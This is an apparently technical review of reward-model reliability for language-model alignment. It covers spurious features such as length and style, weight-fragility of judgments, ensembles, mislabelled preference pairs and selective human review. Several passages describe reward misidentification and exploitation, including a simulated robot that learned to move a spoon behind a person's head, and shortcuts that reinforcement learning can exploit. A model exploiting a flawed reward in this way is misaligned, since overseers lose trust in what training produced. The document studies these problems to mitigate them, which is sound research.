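Stability under changes to the input can be a sign of a spurious feature. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) sorts training images by whether blurring them changes a classifier's prediction. The blur removes fine detail but keeps colour and coarse structure. If a classifier labels a bird as a water bird because of the blue background, the label will probably stay the same after blurring, whereas a label based on beak shape might change.

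### When two features always go together

A small example shows how a spurious feature affects weight-fragility. Suppose a reward model scores answers on a genuine feature, the soundness of the advice, and a spurious one, length. Their weights are θg and θs. In every training pair, the two answers' difference in length is exactly three times their difference in soundness. If the difference in soundness is g, the margin is

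θg × g + θs × 3g = (θg + 3θs) × g.

The training pairs can therefore determine only the sum θg + 3θs. If a sum of 1 best fits the raters' choices, the weights (1, 0), which ignore length, fit the data exactly as well as (0, 1/3), which ignore soundness.

Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Even a very small penalty selects the solution with the smallest value of θg² + θs², which is (0.1, 0.3). Length then supplies 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, or 90 percent, of each unit of margin in the training pairs. Weight decay favours length because length varies more, so a smaller weight on it produces the same margin.

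Suppose that in a new pair, answer A is one unit sounder than answer B but three units shorter. A's margin over B is 0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.8, so the model wrongly scores B higher. Every training run with this weight decay reaches the same weights regardless of the seed, and so makes the same error. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percent of each weight typically moves the margin by only about 0.09, so it practically never reverses the judgment. Round-to-nearest quantization at 4 bits, with one scale for both weights, changes the weights to about (0.086, 0.3) and the margin to −0.81.

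Noise along the direction that the data leave undetermined has a very different effect. That direction is (3, −1)/√10, because raising θg by 3 and lowering θs by 1 leaves θg + 3θs unchanged. Moving the weights a distance t along it changes this pair's margin by 6t/√10, or about 1.9t. If t has a standard deviation of 1, the flip probability is Φ(−0.8/1.9), or about 34 percent. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the probability is practically zero. A tester cannot use the training loss to choose between these standard deviations, because the loss is the same everywhere along this direction.

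A tester could therefore call the same wrong judgment stable or fragile, depending on the perturbation. Even with noise in the undetermined direction, how fragile a judgment is does not match how much it relies on length. The table gives the flip probabilities for four pairs when t has a standard deviation of 1.

| A's lead in soundness | A's lead in length | Margin | Basis of the judgment | Flip probability |
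|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 90% length | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −0.8 | Length outweighs soundness | 34% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Length only | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Soundness only | 46% |

The most fragile judgment is correct and depends only on soundness. The judgment on the pair that resembles the training data never flips, though 90 percent of its margin comes from length. Noise in this direction affects a pair only to the extent that the pair breaks the training pattern, and it flips the judgment most easily when the margin is also small.

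The calculation does not depend on which feature is genuine. If length were what mattered and soundness were spurious, the weights, margins and flip probabilities would be the same. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about choosing examples to label, where the inputs alone are not enough to identify which predictive features are spurious.

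Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They model text as the product of genuine and spurious hidden variables, and show that the genuine ones can in theory be identified from data. This result depends on their assumptions about how the text is produced. In the two-feature example, the data and the loss alone don't determine which feature is genuine.

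A single tie could determine both θs and θg. If raters judge two answers that differ only in length to be equally good, the margin should be 0, which requires θs = 0 and therefore θg = 1. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies this idea to preference training by adding the ties that should most reduce reliance on spurious features.

### Disagreement over uncoloured digits

Real networks can disagree strongly after learning a spurious feature. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some training sets, they coloured the images red, green or blue by group. They tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which did not appear in training.

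The measure of disagreement was the epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty, which is highest when each member gives a different answer with full confidence. It was close to the maximum for networks trained with colour in 95 or 100 percent of images. Networks trained without colour disagreed much less consistently. The charts overstate the disagreement across all images because they include only the 20 percent of test images with the least confident predictions.

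A zero has no correct group, so this disagreement cannot be evidence about errors. The researchers also tested uncoloured digits from the three groups. Disagreement was generally weaker, but for networks trained only on coloured images it was still high among the least confident predictions. Those networks classified only 41 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 97 percent for networks trained without colour.

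Wimmer and colleagues also tried a much smaller cue, a single coloured pixel in the corner. When every training image had it, the networks disagreed at first but began to agree later in training. At the end, they still classified only 68 percent of ordinary digits correctly. The researchers point out that models can agree while relying on a shortcut if they all learn the same one.

None of the test images contained the cue, so the networks disagreed when the feature they relied on was missing. This matches the last row of the table above, except that the digit networks were confident, while the margin in that row is small. The experiment did not include digits with the wrong colour, but on those all three networks would probably have followed the colour and agreed on the wrong group.

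Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues show how a model can be confidently wrong when a spurious feature suggests the wrong label. If nearly all training photographs of water birds have water in the background, a classifier may confidently label a water bird on land as a land bird. A search for uncertain cases would then miss the photographs that could correct the classifier.

Choosing the most uncertain examples to label still worked better than choosing at random in their experiments. The team started with 4,000 coloured digits, 10 percent of which reversed the usual relation between colour and label, and compared ways to choose which to label. Choosing the most uncertain digits took about 350 labels to reach 60 percent accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst, a level random choice never reached. Their own method took only 67 labels. It averages uncertainty over all images from one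 source, such as a hospital or a camera, and takes most of its labels from the most uncertain source. Averaging over a group made uncertainty much more useful for finding the exceptions, because it was a noisy guide for single images.

### Features that are easy to learn

In the linear example, the model learned the wrong weights because soundness and length always varied together in the training data. With enough pairs in which they varied separately, a linear model would learn roughly the right weights, but a deep network might still rely too much on length.

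In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They created data with two features, one that predicted the label 90 percent of the time and another that they amplified to make it more available. Networks with nonlinear layers could rely more on the amplified feature even when it predicted the label less well, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it.

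The researchers also analysed a simplified mathematical model of a network with one hidden layer. When two features predict the label equally well, a network of rectified linear units relies more on the more available one, but a linear network does not. In an experiment on images, a standard classifier relied more on a large circle than on a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

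Retraining a reward model from another seed changes neither the architecture nor the data, so all the copies will tend to favour the same easily extracted features. Length and formatting are probably easy to extract because both leave traces throughout an answer. How an answer weighs a father's wishes against a sister's interests is probably much harder to extract. If so, judgments based on length could be more stable than judgments based on relevant considerations like this one.

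Results from a large reward model are consistent with this. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference data, using five seeds, and tested it on RM-Bench. The benchmark includes each answer in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in hard pairs.

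The five reward models averaged 87.6 percent accuracy on the easy pairs and 42.4 percent on the hard ones, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.3 and 1.2 points, so all five were wrong on more than half of the hard pairs. Two models that are each wrong on 58 percent of pairs must both be wrong on at least 16 percent of them, and the overlap is probably much larger if style causes most of the errors.

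In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that accurate reward models for simulated robots relied on spurious features. They trained the models on about 52,000 comparisons of robot movements. In one task, a robot fed a person with a spoon. The spoon approached from the front in most training examples, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant a better movement. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, instead of a smaller absolute distance.

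This reward model agreed with 97.6 percent of preferences in the test data. A robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the success rates were 1 percent with the learned reward and 97 percent with the true reward. The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the failures did not come from poor optimisation.

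A copy that used the absolute distance would also have done well on the test data, and would have differed from this one mainly on movements behind the head. Tien and colleagues did not compare judgments across perturbed versions of a reward model, so it is unknown whether retrained copies differ there.

### Flat minima and better features

If relying on spurious features made a model more sensitive to small changes in its weights, training for low sensitivity should favour genuine features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that aims to keep the loss low when the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

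Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested whether SAM helps networks learn several correlated features. They measured how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the network's internal state, using data in which the features were no longer correlated. SAM lowered the error for the harder feature from 20.9 to 15.1 percent on photographs of celebrities, and from 21.8 to 19.7 percent on photographs of birds.

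But Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to computing the gradient at perturbed weights, not to flatness. In their analysis, this spreads each update more evenly over the training examples and slows the learning of features that the network already represents well, which gives the network more opportunity to learn the remaining features.

The improvement also extended to spurious features. The harder feature was gender in the celebrity photographs and the background in the bird photographs, which researchers usually treat as spurious in those datasets. SAM made both features easier to read from the network, which could help someone correct the model later, but it did not determine which one the model should use. Dinh and colleagues showed that flatness also depends partly on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

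### Finding style bias by sampling weights

Small changes to the weights can help locate a spurious preference if the tester already knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues sampled sets of weights near their trained Gemma reward model. For each set, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. They then computed, for each training pair z,

χ(z) = −Cov( benchmark loss, loss on z − average training loss ).

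This quantity, called a *susceptibility*, predicts how the benchmark loss would change if pair z had more weight in training. For example, if the loss on hard pairs tends to rise when the loss on z falls, then χ(z) is positive, and giving z more weight should make the model worse on hard pairs.

The team used these numbers to reweight every training pair, aiming to lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy ones, and then retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on hard pairs and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on easy pairs, while the average hardly changed. The gap between easy and hard pairs, a measure of how much style matters, shrank from 45 to 17 points.

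This is good evidence that how losses vary near a trained reward model contains information about its reliance on style. The same new weights also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model. The method had therefore identified something about the training data as well as one model.

However, the spurious feature was already built into RM-Bench, which pairs correct content with plain style and wrong content with rich style, so the researchers did not have to find it. They also measured how losses rise and fall together, not how many judgments flip. A pair of answers could contribute strongly to this covariance without its judgment ever flipping.

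### Four combinations

A judgment can be stable or fragile under weight changes and, in either case, can rest on genuine or spurious features, which gives four combinations. Many real judgments rest on a mixture of both kinds of feature, so the examples below are simplified.

| | Mainly genuine features | Mainly spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight-stable** | A user reports chest pain. One answer says to call an ambulance and the other says to sleep it off. They have the same length and tone, and every copy of the model prefers the first. | A long, well-formatted answer to a coding question is wrong and a short one is right. Every copy prefers the long one. |
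| **Weight-fragile** | Two equally long answers to the daughter's question about her father's diagnosis weigh his wishes and her sister's interests differently. The margin is close to zero and changes sign between copies. | Two answers give the same sound advice, but one has a cheerful opening. Some copies prefer the opening and others penalise it. |

Some evidence exists for both kinds of judgment in the right-hand column. All five Gemma reward models that Wang and colleagues trained strongly favored style, and the T5 reward models in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues shared a preference for lists. But the sentence-similarity models that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, even though they were equally accurate.

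Most copies will probably use a spurious feature if it makes them more accurate in training or is much easier to learn than the alternatives, as with the ink marks in the skin cancer photographs. Testing for weight-fragility would then mostly find the spurious features that mattered least for training, though even a weak preference can do harm if it concerns, say, a minority group.

No one knows how common each combination is. Shewale and colleagues rounded reward models to 4 bits and found that adversarial instruction-following pairs flipped most often, and that the flip rate for code pairs reached 8.5 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to the difficulty of the pairs. A spurious feature competing with a genuine one would also narrow the margin, but so would a genuine feature the model can barely detect.

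A literature search found no study that measures both weight-fragility and reliance on a spurious feature for the same judgments of a language reward model. The methods to do this already exist.

### An experiment on language reward models

The experiment would need a measure of how much each judgment depends on a feature. Take length, and suppose answer A is short and answer B is long. A language model rewrites each answer to the other length and then back again, as in RATE. This gives a short and a long version of both, all of which have passed through the rewriter. The ordinary margin and the margin with length held equal are then

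m = r(A short) − r(B long)

m₀ = r(A short) − r(B short).

The difference d = m − m₀ is the contribution of length to the margin. The two long versions would give a second estimate of m₀, and a large gap between the two estimates would show that length interacts with the rest of the answer. In the two-feature example, the pair the model misjudged has m = −0.8, m₀ = 0.1 and d = −0.9, so equalising length would correct the judgment.

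Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, but their method estimates an average effect, in which the errors of individual rewrites cancel. For single pairs, the experiment would need several rewrites of each answer and people to check that the content of some of them had stayed the same. Removing the length direction from the model's internal states, as Fein and colleagues did, would give an independent estimate of d.

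The next step is to measure fragility under several kinds of weight change, because the two-feature example shows that they can give different results. A reasonable set would include four rounding methods, ten new fine-tuning seeds, noise in the directions where the loss is flat, and at least one other base model. The test should exclude versions that lose accuracy overall or in any one subject.

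The main comparison would be between two groups of pairs with similar margins, to test whether judgments flip more often in the group where length contributes more to them. If the flip rates were 10 and 5 percent, about 430 pairs in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

The experiment also needs a control with a genuine feature. A rewriter could insert a factual error into an answer and then correct it, which would measure how much each judgment depends on accuracy. If judgments that depend heavily on accuracy flip as often as those that depend heavily on length, fragility is a sign of reliance on one strong feature, whether genuine or spurious. This result is plausible because of the symmetry in the two-feature example.

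Planting a feature in the training data would remove doubts about what counts as spurious. The experimenters could add a meaningless closing phrase to the preferred answer in 50, 95 or 100 percent of training pairs, then test the reward model on pairs in which the phrase accompanies the better answer, the worse answer or neither. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) did something similar with an image classifier that had learned to rely on a small patch. Adding the patch to images changed 33.5 percent of the classifier's predictions, compared with 1.2 percent for a classifier trained without the patch. Training on relevant counterexamples reduced the 33.5 percent to about 10 percent.

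For reward models, the most important pairs are those in which the phrase appears with the worse answer. If the copies all follow the phrase, they agree on the wrong answer, and weight-fragility doesn't reveal the error. Weight-fragility would help detect the shortcut if the copies disagreed more on these pairs than on pairs with similar margins but without the phrase. The results of Wimmer and colleagues suggest that disagreement may instead be greatest where the phrase is missing.

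Existing benchmarks are not ideal for the version of the experiment that uses natural features, because their labels may correlate with length or formatting. *UNMASK* (2026) searched six subsets of RewardBench 2 for such patterns. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the Ties subset, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0. Only the subset on following precise instructions had no significant features among 95 candidates. The experiment would therefore need new pairs in which length and formatting favour the better answer exactly half the time.

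Spurious features are harder to identify in value judgments than in tests with planted phrases. When the question is about a family secret, most people would call the length of an answer spurious, but a warm tone might be part of what makes the advice good. The experimenters would have to decide which features count as spurious before seeing which judgments flipped, and report separately any features their reviewers could not agree on.

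## Can weight fragility tell people which value judgments to review?

A developer who trains a language model on a reward model's judgments can pay people to check only a small share of them. Weight-fragility offers one way to choose that share:

1. Score both answers in every pair and record the margin.
2. Score the same pairs with altered versions of the model, such as rounded copies, retrained copies and a model built from another base. Leave out any version that is less accurate overall.
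3. Rank the judgments by fragility, for instance by the share of versions that reverse them.
4. Send the most fragile judgments to people, without showing them the model's verdict.
5. Replace the model's judgment with the reviewers' where they differ. If reviewers cannot settle a pair, or nobody is available to look at it, either drop it from training or lower the reward for the uncertain answer.

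Suppose a reward model makes 1,000 judgments, 100 of them wrong, and the developer can review only 100. Suppose also that the 100 most fragile judgments contain 40 of the errors. If reviewers correct all 40 and change nothing else, accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent. Reviewing 100 random judgments would find about 10 errors and raise accuracy to about 91 percent. Dropping the 100 most fragile judgments without review would leave 900, of which 93.3 percent are right.

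Real reviewers also make mistakes. The model was already right on 60 of the 100 fragile judgments, so reviewers improve on it only if they are right more than 60 percent of the time. If they were right 73 percent of the time, which is about how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another, overall accuracy would reach only 91.3 percent.

Finding 40 errors in the top 100 is realistic under good conditions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and ranked 37,614 new comparisons by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble was right on 92.0 percent of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4 percent in the highest-variance tenth. But another model supplied all the labels, so the test had no noise from human raters. The variance of a predicted probability also tends to be largest when the probability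 is near one half, so ranking by margin might have worked about as well.

### The errors that review would miss

In the example, 60 of the 900 stable judgments are still wrong, or one in 15. Many of these errors probably come from shortcuts that every version learned, such as favouring long answers or agreeing with the user. If all the versions share a base model, others may come from a preference inherited from it. Some will repeat the original raters' mistakes. If most raters overlooked the sister's interests in questions about family secrets, every version will have learned to overlook them too.

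These errors are more likely than the fragile ones to form patterns that reinforcement learning can exploit. Afrin and Shihab warn that filtering out disagreement can remove difficult cases while keeping confidently wrong ones. In the example, dropping the fragile judgments raises stable errors from 6 to 6.7 percent of the data.

A developer should therefore also review some stable judgments at random. Reviewing 150 of them would uncover only about ten errors. But if seven of those ten favoured the longer answer, the developer would have found a cause that might explain dozens of other errors.

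### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The closest tests of this procedure use a stronger AI judge in place of people. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by sending uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, though the gain on safety questions was small. Uncertain pairs also took longer to judge. Their RewardBench run took 540 seconds when they sent the 719 most uncertain pairs and 361 seconds when they sent 719 random ones. Selecting pairs by uncertainty still gave better results for the same amount of time. The run with 719 uncertain pairs reached 90.6 percent accuracy, while a run with 1,270 random pairs took about as long and reached 89.1 percent. People would probably also need longer for uncertain cases, so the number of reviews would understate the time required.

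The benefit was smaller when the judgments were used to train a language model. Sending 18.3 percent of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 gave the trained model a win rate of 29.8 percent on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat. Sending a similar share at random gave 28.5 percent, and sending none gave 28.1 percent. Sending smaller shares at random did worse than sending none, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

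Xu and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, which set the margin to zero. Human reviewers of value judgments need that option too, because otherwise they have to pick a winner even when two answers are equally defensible.

How much review a system needs depends on the model that judges first. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast decision models that send low-confidence cases to a slower generative judge, Claude Opus. On LLMBar, the instruction-following test, a weak first model had to send 80 percent of cases to Opus to come within a point of Opus's accuracy. A stronger one, pplx-decider 1.2, matched Opus's 91.7 percent accuracy while sending 17 percent. On the harder JudgeBench, it sent 41 percent and still fell about three points short of Opus. Confidence was measured from a single model, as a margin is, so these results support selective review in general more than they support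 weight perturbation.

Some developers already drop the cases they cannot settle. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for reward models that score AI agents. Three AI judges rated each attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Ties, scores at least two points apart, and conflicting safety warnings triggered a second review, and the researchers discarded any cases that remained ambiguous. This makes the labels cleaner, but the benchmark cannot show how a reward model handles ambiguous cases, which may be the ones that matter most for value judgments.

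### Finding mislabelled preference pairs

Developers can also use several reward models to check the human labels they trained on. In an early example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data from the AI company Anthropic about helpful and harmless answers, changing only the order of the examples. For each training pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten models' margins, meaning the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

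The mean margin was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rater's rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on the rater's choice. To check whether such labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the human ones on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins, 54.4 percent of those with margins near zero and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest.

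Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths made the models much better. Models trained on either of the next two tenths learned almost nothing.

The method looks for pairs on which the models agree with each other and disagree with the rater, so its success does not show that fragility finds bad labels. Three of the paper's examples show how such disagreement differs from fragility. The last column applies the earlier flip formula, Φ(−|mean| / standard deviation).

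| Request | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Flip probability | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | near 0 | Wrong label |
| Help with a running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | about 50% | Ambiguous |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | near 0 | Strong preference |

Reviewers who ranked pairs by fragility would select the pair about the running routine, where the two answers are nearly identical clarifying questions, and would miss the mislabeled pair. Ranking by standard deviation alone would be no better, because the pair about the singer's address has the largest standard deviation. Across the dataset, standard deviation was highest for pairs with extreme means in either direction.

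Reversing labels that conflict with the models' scores is risky if the models share a bias. Suppose they all score longer answers too highly, and a rater correctly chose a short one. The label will look wrong, and reversing it will strengthen the bias. GPT-4 may have the same bias, so its agreement with the models is not fully independent evidence that the label is wrong. A label can also look wrong because the rater holds a minority view.

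Wang and colleagues found a different problem with the strongest preferences. When they trained a model only on the tenth of pairs with the highest mean margins, its training loss fell quickly towards zero but its validation loss rose, and they concluded that it had learned surface patterns. In the pair about the singer's address, for example, the chosen answer is a flat refusal, which a model could learn to recognise without learning anything about privacy. The loss curves alone do not show which patterns the model learned, but the result fits the earlier evidence that stable judgments can depend on spurious features.

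Label smoothing reduced the problem. It treats each label as slightly uncertain, for example as a 90 percent chance that the chosen answer is better, so training stops widening an already large margin.

Training can give suspect labels less weight instead of reversing them. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and trains less on the doubtful ones. In one case, the prompt asked for only a single number between 1 and 14. The answer marked as better gave the right number, then answered several questions nobody had asked. *RE-PO* estimated a 3.7 percent chance that this label was correct. When the rater was right, reducing a label's weight does less harm than reversing it, though a minority view still loses influence.

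### Lowering the reward for uncertain answers

A developer who has no reviewers can instead lower the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model to give each answer a score r and a variance Λ. They then chose among answers using either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

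If answer A scores 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and answer B scores 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, an ordinary reward model ranks B higher. With the first formula and k = 1, A's score becomes 2.5 and B's becomes 2.4, so A ranks higher.

The experiment used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained a reward model with 70 million parameters to imitate it. A language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, the small model's top-scored answers at first got better by the large model's standard and then got worse, because a larger pool contains more answers that the small model overrates. Both penalties reduced this decline. A plain ensemble also did much better than a single reward model.

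Shared uncertainty affects the two penalties differently. If all the answers to a prompt share an independent source of variance, such as uncertainty about the arbitrary constant in their scores, the variance penalty subtracts the same extra amount from each score and leaves their order unchanged. With the standard deviation penalty, shared variance shrinks the differences between the answers' penalties. In the example above, a shared variance of 4 would reduce the gap between the answers' penalties from 0.5 to 0.17, and B would win again. Yang and colleagues found the two types of penalty about equally good, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty.

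Later evidence is less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five scores selected a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the problems, and penalising uncertainty raised this to 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. The language model that wrote the answers was too weak to produce a correct one for 59 percent of the problems, so the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit. Banerjee and colleagues got safer results in RLHF by penalising variance, but a stronger penalty on every answer might have achieved some of that improvement.

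On value questions, the penalty has the side effect of favouring answers that resemble the training data, so thoughtful advice on an unusual family problem could lose to a familiar platitude. A human reviewer could recognise that the advice was better, but the penalty measures only how unusual it is.

### Choosing what to label for further training

Reviewed judgments can also serve as new training data. Like Gleave and Irving's active learning test, a 2026 pilot by Afrin and Shihab found no reliable advantage in choosing disputed cases over random ones.

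The pilot trained two versions of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on preference pairs for three rounds. One version used the prompts on which several reward models disagreed most, and the other used the same number of random prompts. A separate judge then scored both versions on 120 new prompts. The version trained on disputed prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three repetitions with different seeds. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

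Three repetitions are too few to rule out a useful gain. The researchers also used an exact test, which calculates how often random changes of sign would give a result this extreme. Three repetitions allow only eight combinations of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, which is what they got.

The pilot also labeled every pair, including the disputed ones, with the average of the reward models' scores rather than human judgments, so the disputed prompts added no new information about what people prefer. Human labels on the same prompts might have helped more.

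### Making the models agree

Another response to conflicting models is to edit their predictions until they match. If a lender rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant has good reason to challenge the decision. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) offers several ways to remove such conflicts.

Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, starts with the two models that disagree most on a set of labelled cases. It collects the cases on which one model's predicted probability is clearly higher than the other's, and finds which model fits those labels worse. It then shifts that model's predictions by

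z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(c̄ − f̄),

where f̄ is the model's average prediction on those cases, ȳ the average label, c̄ the average prediction of all the models, and λ a number between 0 and 1. If f̄ is 0.7, ȳ is 0.4, c̄ is 0.5 and λ is one half, the shift is −0.25. The method keeps the shift only if it improves the fit, applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction, and moves on to another pair.

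The researchers tested this on 25 models for each of four datasets, covering income, reoffending, moving house and travel time. The rate at which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91 to 99.8 percent. On three datasets, accuracy was within 1 percent of the accuracy from simply averaging the models, and on the fourth it was 2.6 percent higher.

Reconciling the models did much less to bring their predictions closer to the facts. The average gap between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar labelled cases shrank by 1 to 5 percent. Haghighat and colleagues explain that reconciliation cannot correct a bias the models share. Their separate method, which corrects each model against nearby labelled cases, reduced the gap more but lowered accuracy when used alone.

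A developer of reward models should review disputed judgments before reconciling them, because reconciliation erases the disagreements that would show reviewers which judgments to check. Value judgments also have no measurable outcome, such as a person's income, to test a model against. The labels are raters' choices, so a model that fits them worse may match the views of a minority of raters.

### Keeping disagreement between people

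Disagreement between models is a fault if it only reflects the random seed. Disagreement between people may reflect different values, and some researchers want reward models to preserve it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small ensemble whose members disagree in the same proportions as people do. If 60 percent of people think the daughter should keep her father's secret, then members with 60 percent of the ensemble's total weight should prefer that answer. The researchers call this *pairwise calibration* and measure the error as the average of

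(share of the ensemble preferring A − share of people preferring A)².

A single reward model that always gives the majority verdict has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 on this question. Combining two models with opposite verdicts, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error to zero.

An ensemble does not need a member for every person. Suppose a reward function could represent each person's preferences exactly, and a developer picked k people at random. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error in the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five people would keep that error at or below 0.01. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove members with extreme views without losing much calibration.

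The team trained one reward model at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that always gives the majority verdict. However, an ordinary reward model can also express a 60 to 40 split, through a margin of about 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparison ignores this because it counts only which answer wins. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that a language model trained to maximise a single score will tend to give the majority's answer every time.

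A developer can use several reward models to train several language models. A system could then show users a range of answers, let them choose a viewpoint, or pick one at random in proportion to its support. However, the reward models need not correspond to real groups. Infinitely many combinations of individual preferences produce the same preference shares for every pair of answers, so a developer cannot tell from the data which combination is correct.

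This changes how to interpret a flip. Members of a pairwise-calibrated ensemble are supposed to disagree about the father's secret, so sending every such disagreement to reviewers as a possible error would defeat the ensemble's purpose. Retrained copies of an ordinary reward model might also split 60 to 40, but nothing in their training makes that split match the division among people.

### Separating different values from missing knowledge

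In *PRISM*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to represent differences in values separately from uncertainty. They add eight scoring heads to a fixed language model with 3 billion parameters. Each head gives an answer a mean score and a standard deviation, and a small network sets the weight of each head for a given prompt. Differences between the heads' means are meant to represent different preferences, and the standard deviations to represent uncertainty.

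In the first stage of training, the probability that a head prefers A to B is approximately

σ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²)) ),

where μ is a mean, s a standard deviation and σ the sigmoid function. A difference of 2 between the means gives a probability of 88 percent if both standard deviations are zero, but 71 percent if the variances add up to 10. A head with large standard deviations also learns less from the pair, which leaves the others to specialise in it.

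The heads specialised without labels for which preference each pair expressed. One was best on humour and storytelling, and another on rigour and factual accuracy. On a dataset where the better answer depends on a stated criterion, the model was right 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.9 percent for a model with a single score. Most of that gap probably arises because the single-score model never received the criterion. An earlier multi-head model that received it reached 82.2 percent.

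The standard deviations are weaker evidence of missing knowledge. They were about 25 percent higher on RewardBench than on data like the training set, as expected if they measure unfamiliarity. But Zhou and colleagues also show that a head learns to raise its standard deviation when training pairs conflict, and pairs can conflict because people hold different values. The standard deviations may therefore partly reflect disagreement between people.

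Reinforcement learning with the full model gave steadier results than with a single score, where the win rate collapsed after an early peak. On a later chat benchmark, a version that kept the eight heads but ignored the standard deviations scored only 0.4 to 1.0 points lower than the full model.

### Should a system give one answer or several?

Supporters of plural reward models argue that a single score hides disagreement among people. Zhou and colleagues say that the score approximates an average annotator who may not represent any coherent group. Halpern and colleagues add that RLHF amplifies the majority's view, so a 60-40 split among people can become near unanimity in the language model's answers.

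One answer is fairer, the argument goes, because people with the same problem should get the same treatment. If a system samples from several viewpoints, one daughter could get advice to keep the secret and another to reveal it, by chance. A consistent rule is also easier to inspect and challenge. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, though they note that an answer that seems neutral can still be framed in a biased way.

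Both arguments are sound, but they concern different disagreements. Forcing the models to agree means choosing a side when people are divided, but not when nearly everyone agrees and only the models differ. The developer cannot tell which situation applies from a reward model's flips, and so needs several human opinions on each disputed judgment.

| | Reviewers mostly agree | Reviewers are divided |
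|---|---|---|
| **Versions of the model disagree** | The training data left the question open. Add the reviewers' labels. | The question is contested. Record the split, and use a tie or present both views. |
| **Versions of the model agree** | Keep the judgment if reviewers share it. Otherwise look for a shared error. | The model's consistency hides a real division. Reduce the margin or present both views. |

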